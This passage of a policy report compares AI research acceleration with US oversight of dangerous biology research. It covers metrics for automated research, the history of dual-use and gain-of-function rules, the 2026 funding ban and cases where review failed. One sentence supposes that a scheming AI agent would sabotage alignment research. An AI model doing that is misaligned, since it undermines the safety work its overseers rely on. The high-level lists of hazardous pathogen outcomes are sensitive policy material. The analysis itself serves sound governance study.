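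OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, though it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

If METR's estimate is right and applies to the whole industry, the speedup would matter more than any spillover considered so far. If capabilities research went twice as fast, the dangerous system in the model would arrive in month 12 instead of month 24. Alignment research at its old pace would be 18 months late. If it also doubled in speed, it would be ready in month 15, three months late, but everyone else would have half as long to prepare. To be ready in time, alignment research would have to go at two and a half times its old pace.

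### Which side speeds up first

Timing matters as much as the size of the speed-up. Suppose capabilities research doubles in speed today, while alignment research continues at its old pace for a while and then quadruples in speed. If alignment research speeds up in month 6, alignment is ready in month 12, just in time. If it speeds up in month 9, alignment is about two months late, even though its agents speed up research twice as much as the capabilities agents do.

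Besides clearer scores, capabilities research has the advantages of larger profits and more public material for agents to learn from. A scheming agent would also have more reason to sabotage alignment research than capabilities research. But alignment experiments often need less compute, while new pretraining methods need large training runs that agents can't shorten by thinking faster. Some safety work, such as building safeguards around untrusted agents or testing models for dangerous skills, may also be quick to automate because much of it is engineering. Theoretical work on alignment will probably be automated last.

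The published figures on research speed don't show whether alignment or capabilities research is ahead. METR measured how fast the capabilities of Anthropic's models improve. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can quickly reduce alignment failures that have good benchmarks, but not that agents have sped up alignment research as a whole. Compute gives a partial answer. In the July week when safety used 6% of Anthropic's research compute, EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12%, but that figure doesn't show how much of this work was for safety.

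### What to measure

Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. In November 2026, OpenAI set out a broader list of measures, including spending on agents relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments they run, and an internal capabilities index. The number of experiments combines alignment and capabilities work, so developers would have to report the two separately to show which is growing faster.

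Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to do this for compute. Each company would log each workload's computing time, user, model and data. It would then classify each workload as capabilities work or something else and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

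The work most likely to have spillovers is hard to classify. A training run that rewards a model for correct reasoning, for example, could count as either alignment or capabilities. Companies would also have an incentive to mislabel work if the totals limited what they could do. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand this pressure, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research, but it might not show whether a safety share as small as Anthropic's had doubled or disappeared.

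Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra explains, the company crosses it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. There was a similar disagreement about a separate early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

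## How does dual-use review work in the life sciences?

In the United States, certain risky biology experiments must pass a separate review to receive federal funding. Reviewers consider what could happen if an organism escaped or someone misused the results. The problem resembles capability spillover because one experiment can produce both useful and dangerous knowledge. For example, a study of how a virus evades a vaccine can help people design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

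The US government has issued five sets of rules since 2012. It has defined risky research by the organism, the experiment and the likely result, and has usually changed the definition after a controversy or an outbreak.

### Seven experiments of concern

The criteria go back to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven "experiments of concern" that should need approval in advance. These were experiments that would:

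1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list doesn't name any pathogens. The National Academies committee worried that someone would steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, and that published knowledge or techniques would help someone create a new one. A list of known pathogens would do little to prevent the second. The government was also spending much more on biodefence research, which the committee thought was the most likely to have dangerous uses.

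Still, the committee did not want to ban any area of research. It preferred to build channels of communication between scientists and the government, so that both would know about problems early. The biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 US institutions would handle approval, and scientists would keep control over what they published. The committee also wanted an international forum, because it expected rules for US researchers alone to have little effect.

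In 2004 the U.S. government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise it on dual-use research. The board's charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defined this as legitimate biological research "that may be misused to pose a biologic threat", a definition broad enough to cover almost any work on infectious disease.

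The board therefore proposed a narrower category in 2007, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes most basic science, which would need much more development before it could do harm.

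### A list of agents, then a definition of pandemic risk

These definitions had little effect until 2011, when two teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the term "gain of function" then became common in policy debates. In biology, the term means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but policymakers came to use it for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

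The government responded in March 2012 with a policy that counted a project as DURC if it used one of 15 agents, could produce one of seven effects, and met a definition close to the board's. The agents were H5N1 and 14 others (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*). Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded. They looked at a few hundred that used the listed agents, and only a handful met the criteria, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

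That first policy put the duty on funding agencies, which may not know what happens in a laboratory after they award a grant. A 2014 policy extended the duty to researchers and their institutions. *History of Research Oversight Policies*, from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, explains that institutions know their own research best. A scientist whose project raised concerns had to tell the institution, which then assessed the project and reported to the government. An institution that didn't do this risked losing federal money.

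The bird flu experiments also led to separate rules for pandemic risk. In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO). Klotz and Koblentz note that the framework came after six years of debate.

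P3CO covered experiments expected to create an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen. A pathogen counted as potentially pandemic if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and as enhanced if the experiment had made it more transmissible or virulent. A panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits before the government funded the work. The framework didn't depend on a list of agents, so reviewers had to predict the properties of a pathogen that didn't exist yet.

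COVID-19 exposed a weakness in that definition. The disease killed a small share of the people it infected, but it infected so many that it still did enormous harm. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity board proposed extending review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. The board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy. According to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), it replaced the short list of pathogens with broad categories and covered threats to crops and livestock as well as to people. The policy had two tiers, with the stricter review for work that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported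 that the reasons for the change included the pandemic and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspending federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The September deadline passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025), and the replacement came the following July.

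### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, but the White House released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for the riskiest work, for which earlier policies required extra review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The official aim, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, was to turn several "complex and subjective policies" into one clear standard.

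The ban applies to dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A project falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
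4. making it more stable or transmissible, or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

These outcomes are almost word for word the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and most of them were already in the Fink report. But the Fink committee wanted a local committee to approve such experiments, while the 2026 policy can rule out federal money for them. It also applies to any biological agent, not only the 15 on the 2012 list. The first outcome includes making "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

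To count as DGOF, research must both achieve one of these outcomes and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example in the policy is an uncontrolled outbreak that hospitalizes so many people that the health system can't function properly. The harm can also come from information, so an experiment could qualify because of what people learn from it.

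Without this condition, the policy would ban much ordinary biology, since researchers often change which cells a virus can infect or make bacteria resistant to a drug. But to apply it, reviewers have to imagine how a laboratory result could turn into a national emergency, and they may disagree about how likely that is.

The policy has a separate category, potential DGOF, for research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies can fund this research after an outside review. Experts must see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, so technical possibility alone isn't enough for an experiment to qualify. Whether an agency can fund a project therefore depends on the difference between a "substantial risk", which rules out funding, and a "non-trivial likelihood", which leads to a review, but the policy doesn't give a probability for either.

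It also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or by institutions and people of concern elsewhere abroad. For research in other countries, agencies must check that local oversight meets US standards.

### One project's path through the review

Suppose a university microbiologist wants to learn how the tuberculosis bacterium could become resistant to a new antibiotic. The laboratory would grow the bacteria with the drug and look for mutations in the survivors. Doctors could use the results to recognise resistance early, but the laboratory would also have a drug-resistant strain.

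Before applying for a federal grant, the microbiologist must compare the project with the definitions and attest to the conclusion in writing. Drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. The societal consequences are harder to judge. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and other drugs can treat it, but a resistant outbreak could still burden hospitals. The microbiologist decides that the project is potential DGOF.

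The microbiologist then writes an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the project and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include someone from the local community on the committee. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

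The funding agency checks the attestation itself. If it is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it doesn't become DGOF research. For example, the microbiologist might propose using a weakened strain that doesn't make healthy people ill. The plan can also include tighter limits on laboratory access, better cybersecurity and early notice to journals, but a secure laboratory alone doesn't make a DGOF experiment eligible for funding.

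These documents go to a single review body for the whole federal government. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up. It should make a recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if the government asks for a faster review because of an emergency or national security. The agency then makes the funding decision.

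If the project gets the money, the IRE checks at least once a year that the microbiologist is following the plan. Suppose that in the second year the team finds that the weakened strain also resists a standard tuberculosis drug. The team must stop and tell both the university and the agency, within 24 hours if the work might now meet the full definition of DGOF.

### What happens if a researcher gets it wrong

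The microbiologist could instead have attested that the project wasn't even potential DGOF. The funding agency might disagree, since it has to look for risky projects that researchers failed to identify. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. Even at 25%, a false attestation has a three-in-four chance of not being audited, and the policy sets no minimum rate.

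Severe penalties make up for some of this. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to failures to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research. Grant terms must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that lies could face a case under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

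Because an institution can lose five years of funding for missing a risk, a cautious university will probably send doubtful projects to review. It may also discourage its researchers from proposing them, which would reduce the number of reviews but wouldn't show up in any audit.

### Work outside the policy

The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern. Otherwise, a team can develop software, or use an AI model to design a new virus, without breaching the policy. The policy applies once the team proposes to make the virus and the project meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up an interagency group to monitor biology and AI.

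Another set of rules may catch some biological designs made on a computer when a laboratory orders the DNA to build them. An NIH notice from November 2026, included in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules, requires grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Recipients have until July 2027 to comply. Leaders of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had asked Congress in June to make such screening mandatory.

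Privately funded research is also largely outside the policy. An institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its research and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work that others pay for. But the funding ban doesn't apply to that work, and the policy only encourages institutions to prevent it. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything, though ignoring the policy could count against it if it applies for federal money later. The government acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research would require a new law.

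The 2024 policy had the same gap. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, its supporters wrote in *The New York Times* that it was the world's clearest set of rules for this kind of science, but that Congress should extend it to all such research, regardless of who paid for it.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 requires a laboratory to have a federal licence to work with most human pathogens, regardless of who funds it. To get a licence for research, an organisation must explain how it will oversee the work, including how it will identify research with dual-use potential. The licence covers physical activities such as handling and storing pathogens, so it leaves out most purely computational work.

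### What was in force by December 2026

Sources give different dates for when the 2026 policy takes effect. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026, which is about 120 days after the date on the policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) counts the 120 days from the public release, which would make it 25 November. One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 120.

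Counting from 20 July, the government had until 18 October to create the review body and, on the shorter timetable, until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. UCLA (2026) told its researchers in July that they didn't need to do anything immediately.

In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Its list included other NIH notices as recent as 16 November, but no guidance on how NIH would apply this policy. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2025 suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. The new policy had therefore formally replaced the old ones, but its review process did not yet appear to be operating at NIH, by far the largest funder of this research.

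Meanwhile, the suspended projects had to wait, as the imaginary tuberculosis project would have. There were 40 suspended projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to the policy.

### Listing agents or describing outcomes

The 2026 policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The 2012 policy already described outcomes, but a researcher only had to think about them if the project used a listed agent. A few examples show how much difference this makes:

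| Experiment | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Covered | Covered, and probably ineligible for federal funding |
| Making a bat coronavirus spread more easily between people | Not covered, because no coronavirus was on the list | Covered, and probably ineligible for federal funding |
| Testing how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug | Not covered, because tuberculosis was not on the list | Possibly covered, depending on the societal consequences |
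| Reading the genome of a listed agent without changing it | Not covered, because it has none of the seven effects | Not covered, because it has none of the seven outcomes |

The coronavirus example is the best argument for criteria based on outcomes. From 2017, P3CO could have covered that experiment, but only if reviewers thought the virus was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A list reflects the dangers people knew about when they wrote it, so someone has to update it as science changes.

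The tuberculosis example shows that a list can be applied quickly and consistently. Under the 2012 policy, the microbiologist could have checked 15 names and known within a minute that the rules didn't apply. Under the new policy, the answer depends on a judgement about hospitals and outbreaks, and another university might reach a different conclusion about the same experiment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the new policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

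Criteria based on outcomes also mean more work for everyone. In its early checks under the 2012 policy, the government reviewed a few hundred projects. Under the 2026 policy, every life-science proposal for federal funding needs an attestation, including the great majority that nobody would consider dangerous. A short list of agents could still be useful. For example, proposals involving the best-known dangers could go straight to expert review, while researchers assess everything else by its likely outcome.

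## Where has life-science review failed?

US review of risky biology has missed some experiments that needed scrutiny and stopped others that most specialists consider safe. Some of these failures happened because the criteria for risky research were vague or drew the line in the wrong place. Others happened because the people who decided whether a project needed review had reasons to prefer one answer. A third group happened because the rules didn't cover the work or applied too late. Better definitions would fix only the first group, so copying the criteria into AI research would leave the other two problems unsolved.

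### Nobody reviewed the H5N1 studies until they were finished

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way easily. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a modified H5N1 protein into a human flu virus. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because their respiratory systems resemble those of people.

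The Fink report had said seven years earlier that experiments like these should need approval in advance, but the government hadn't required anyone to apply the report's criteria. NIH funded both studies, and officials asked the biosecurity board to judge the risk only after the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. By then the viruses existed, so the board could influence only how much other people learned about them.

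In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. By then it had seen revised papers and learned that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it. The government had also found no practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Both papers came out in full that year.

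Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until January 2013, a month before the US government released two documents on new rules.

An earlier review could have required a weaker strain or a different method, but it would still have had to weigh benefits that experts dispute. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers this dispute. Some of the literature it reviews describes the ferret studies as valuable because they identified mutations that could let H5N1 spread between people. That knowledge may be useful now that the virus is in American dairy cattle, which were the source of 41 confirmed human cases by December 2025.

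Lipsitch doubts that such results transfer well. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that evolution has a large random element, so what happens in one laboratory may not happen elsewhere. GAO also interviewed eight experts about gain-of-function research in general. Four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four said it hadn't.

### Only four projects reached the strictest review

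The health department introduced the P3CO framework in December 2017 to catch such experiments before they were funded. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the department's review panel had seen three proposals by September 2022. All three were about influenza and came from one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). By July 2025 the total had risen to four, or about one every two years.

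Two of the four were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and paused in 2014. So in more than seven years, the framework caught at most two projects that the government hadn't already identified as risky.

Four is small compared with the 21 projects or awards that NIH identified as subject to the 2014 pause. NIH also supports 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involve the agents listed in the dual-use policies. These comparisons are rough, because the pause used a different definition and most work with a listed agent doesn't make the agent more dangerous. There may have been very little research of the kind P3CO covered. GAO concluded that the department had no way to be sure it was seeing all of the relevant projects, though GAO didn't find that NIH had withheld any.

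The main reason was the framework's vague wording. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but the framework didn't specify how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean "more likely than not", but that others might take it to mean certain. A project with a 60% chance of producing such a pathogen would need review only on the first reading. The framework cited examples in an earlier report by the biosecurity board, but these mostly repeated the definition.

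Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that the phrase was subjective, but NIH officials told GAO it was clear enough. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases. GAO recommended a common standard in January 2023, but the health department hadn't produced one by December 2025.

This failure came from the criteria, and a rule for alignment research could easily have the same problem. If the rule covered any method "reasonably anticipated" to improve capabilities but gave no threshold, two honest teams could interpret it differently.

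### Funders decided what other people could review

Even if the wording had been clearer, the agencies funding the research would still have decided what it covered. The P3CO panel could review only what a funding agency referred, and its recommendations weren't binding. At NIAID, a programme officer first looked for projects that might qualify, and a committee within the institute then decided which to refer. Each referral delayed research that the institute wanted to support.

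A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, shows the difficulty. In May 2016, while the funding pause was in force, EcoHealth reported that its partners had already built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. EcoHealth proposed to build more hybrids and to test how well the existing ones infected cells and animals. NIH managers sent the plans to an internal committee, which allowed the work. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, but its account relies on government emails.

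The grant also didn't go through P3CO review. NIH officials told GAO that nobody had shown the bat viruses could infect people, and that the viruses therefore didn't meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH also didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. It called the result unexpected and said the viruses in the study were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it.

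NIH may have applied the definition correctly with the information it had. But it both funded the work and decided whether the work counted as risky, so a reader who distrusts NIH has no reason to accept its decision.

Secrecy made this worse. The health department didn't publish the qualifications of the P3CO panel's members or explain how the panel applied its eight criteria. Officials said staff linked to gain-of-function research had received threats. GAO accepted the concern but couldn't judge whether the panel had the expertise it needed.

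Some evidence favours the agencies. Their officials told GAO that internal committees independent of the funding decision handled referrals, and when GAO checked the two projects that NIAID funded after review, the grant terms matched the panel's recommendations. The agencies had a conflict of interest, but GAO didn't document a case in which it changed a decision.

The 2026 policy moves the review to a body outside any single agency and makes its members' names public. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be able to judge their own work. That slightly overstates the change, because the funding agency still makes the final decision.

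### The 2025 suspensions stopped too much

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 reversed the incentives. Officials could now be accused of disobeying the president if they left a dangerous project off the list, but they risked little by including a harmless one. In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate or suspend projects under the order. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. NIH had stopped about ten times as many projects in a few weeks as P3CO had reviewed in seven years.

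Part of the increase came from a broader definition. P3CO covered only potential pandemic pathogens, which left out tuberculosis. The executive order covered any experiment that might make an agent resistant to treatment, if the consequences could be serious. NIH flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under this heading. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. Some were meant to weaken the bacterium. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH also stopped some antibody projects that didn't work directly with a pathogen.

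*The Washington Post* reported that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had overruled agency experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe.

NIH gave its side in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The agency said it had asked NIAID to list every project that could potentially be dangerous gain-of-function research, but staff had "inappropriately" decided which ones qualified and shortened the list. It said Memoli had ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

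The two accounts give largely the same facts but differ on whether the staff should have used their judgement. Pausing everything that might qualify can make sense if the pause is short and experts quickly release the harmless projects. But a year later, in July 2026, NIH said the projects were still paused. For a laboratory that has to pay staff and keep animals and cultures alive, a suspension that long can amount to cancellation.

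In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology protested that NIH's stop-work orders covered tuberculosis experiments that laboratories had carried out safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025). The letter quotes a researcher who had told *The Washington Post* that people in the field work with viruses every day, and that "nobody would want their staff or their students to get infected."

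That is a good answer to the suggestion that scientists are careless, but it doesn't show whether a particular experiment is too risky. Researchers have strong reasons to avoid an accident in their own laboratory, but weaker reasons to worry about what a stranger might do with their results ten years later.

In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Even so, some critics of gain-of-function research thought the government was doing too little. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason he was disappointed that it wasn't finished on time, and the magazine reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. An agency can stop harmless projects while missing dangerous ones if its criteria don't track the danger closely.

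### Scientists' reactions to the 2026 policy

Many specialists expect the 2026 policy to have the same problem. Lipsitch has wanted stricter rules for years, so his changing views are informative. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, though he regretted that the public wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). He cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the 2026 policy, which he thought could turn out too lax or too strict.

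Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher. She believes the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, as quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. She also says, according to 虎嗅网, that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. A rule based on expected outcomes therefore works worst for the most exploratory research. The duty to report unexpected results helps only partly, because researchers must still predict outcomes before they can apply for funding.

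The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down several of the policy's broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making other countries meet US safety standards, but that at home the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The society has expertise, but it also has an interest in the outcome because it represents many of the scientists whose work the policy restricts.

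Hospital workers were also divided. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asking what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, thought the policy reduced risk while still supporting research.

Doran's question has a reasonable answer, since GAO had found gaps in how agencies referred projects and in what they told the public. But a new committee can't make up for a vague definition. The policy's "substantial risk" is as open to interpretation as the 2017 framework's "reasonably anticipated". The earlier ambiguity may have led to too few referrals, while the new penalties make excessive referrals more likely.

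Frequent changes to the definition may also cause trouble. In *Fauci hearing fact-check*, Gounder counts six rewrites in 13 years. A tuberculosis researcher who planned a five-year project in 2023 could have started it under one definition, had it suspended under another and applied to continue under a third.

### Private money and unlisted viruses

The rules did not cover some work, however well officials applied them. The best-known case is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that nobody had seen in nature for decades. A team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta ordered pieces of horsepox DNA from a commercial supplier, joined them and produced live virus. The team published the work, which cost roughly $100,000, in January 2018.

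Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the project because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried that the paper would help someone use the same method to make smallpox, which was eradicated in the 1970s. US policy on dual-use research didn't apply, because the laboratory was abroad, the money was private, and horsepox wasn't one of the 15 listed agents. Canada's licensing law applies regardless of who pays, but it didn't stop the work either, so wider rules help only if officials also recognise the risk.

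Nobody knows how much similar work private companies fund. White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much of the research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was private. They said the government had written the 2017 rules for federal grants because it believed it funded most of the work. In 2009 GAO had recommended that one federal body track high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the White House disagreed. GAO warned that "unknown actors in unknown locations" could therefore be doing dangerous research.

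One US programme does cover private laboratories. Anyone who holds a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, must register and accept inspections. CDC officials didn't add the virus that causes COVID-19 to the list because hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have worked on treatments. The law let the government waive these requirements for at most 60 days, but the pandemic lasted years.

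The CDC chose a narrower solution in November 2021 and listed certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus. It acted because, seven months earlier, an official at a research institution had volunteered information about a planned experiment. In 2022, researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The new listing didn't cover it, because none of its genetic material came from the original SARS virus.

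According to Bloomfield, the White House wants to use NIH's $48 billion annual budget to influence research it doesn't fund. That still leaves out companies that never apply for a grant.

### Journals rarely stop a paper

Journals are the last check before a result becomes public, and most were poorly prepared to review dual-use research. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, and two colleagues surveyed 400 biomedical journals for a 2011 paper. Of the 155 editors who replied, about 8% said their journal had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6% said it had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. The survey didn't count rejected papers, but so few journals had reviewed dual-use research that they can't have rejected many papers because of it.

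Some of them may have handled such papers without noticing. GAO cites a 2001 experiment in which researchers created a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccination. Its publication raised fears that terrorists could modify smallpox in the same way.

A careful journal can't do much alone. *Science* turned down the horsepox paper, partly because it thought the scientific interest didn't justify the effort of a dual-use review. The team then took it to *PLOS ONE*, whose committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Authors can keep submitting until a journal says yes, so the most permissive editor effectively sets the standard. Editors also see a paper after the authors have done the work, presented it at conferences and discussed it with colleagues. In the H5N1 case, the journals waited for the government's advice and then published everything.

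### How much harm has review prevented?

Failures of review are easier to list than successes, because nothing happens when review succeeds. GAO found no agreed case of an illness or outbreak caused by gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of its eight experts couldn't name a definite one, while the eighth believed that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt." Supporters of the old system can cite the lack of confirmed accidents as evidence that review worked, but critics can attribute it to luck.

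The record can't show how well review prevents the worst accidents, because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research has a 1 in 500 chance each year of starting a pandemic, and that good review halves that chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a pandemic would rise only from about 98% to 99%, so we could learn almost nothing about the quality of review from a decade without one. Smaller accidents are a better guide. In 2014, CDC staff accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cold room.

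The strongest evidence that review reduced risk is that it changed projects. Of the four projects that NIH referred under P3CO, three went ahead after researchers modified them or removed parts, and NIH didn't fund the fourth. NIH funded one influenza proposal only after the applicants switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

Other changes happened earlier and left no public record. When NIAID's committee found that a proposal would need a P3CO review, the applicants could go ahead with it, drop or modify the risky part, or submit something new. Those who dropped or modified the risky part reduced the risk without adding to the count of four. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist who defends the existing system, told PolitiFact that research institutions and funders already review experiments carefully, though she accepts that they could improve. If many applicants changed their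 plans at this stage, the low number of referrals is partly a sign of success.

The government has some of the information that would show whether she is right. Agencies have had to report to the White House twice a year on their dual-use projects, including the steps they took to reduce the risks, but they don't publish most of this information. FDA officials told GAO they had never turned down a pathogen project because of its risks, which could mean the proposals were safe or the reviewers were lenient. In January 2026 GAO recommended that the health department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the changes researchers made and the number of projects involved. CDC officials supported releasing general information of this kind, but the department neither agreed nor disagreed, and promised more openness once a new policy was in place.

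## What would a screen for automated alignment research look like?

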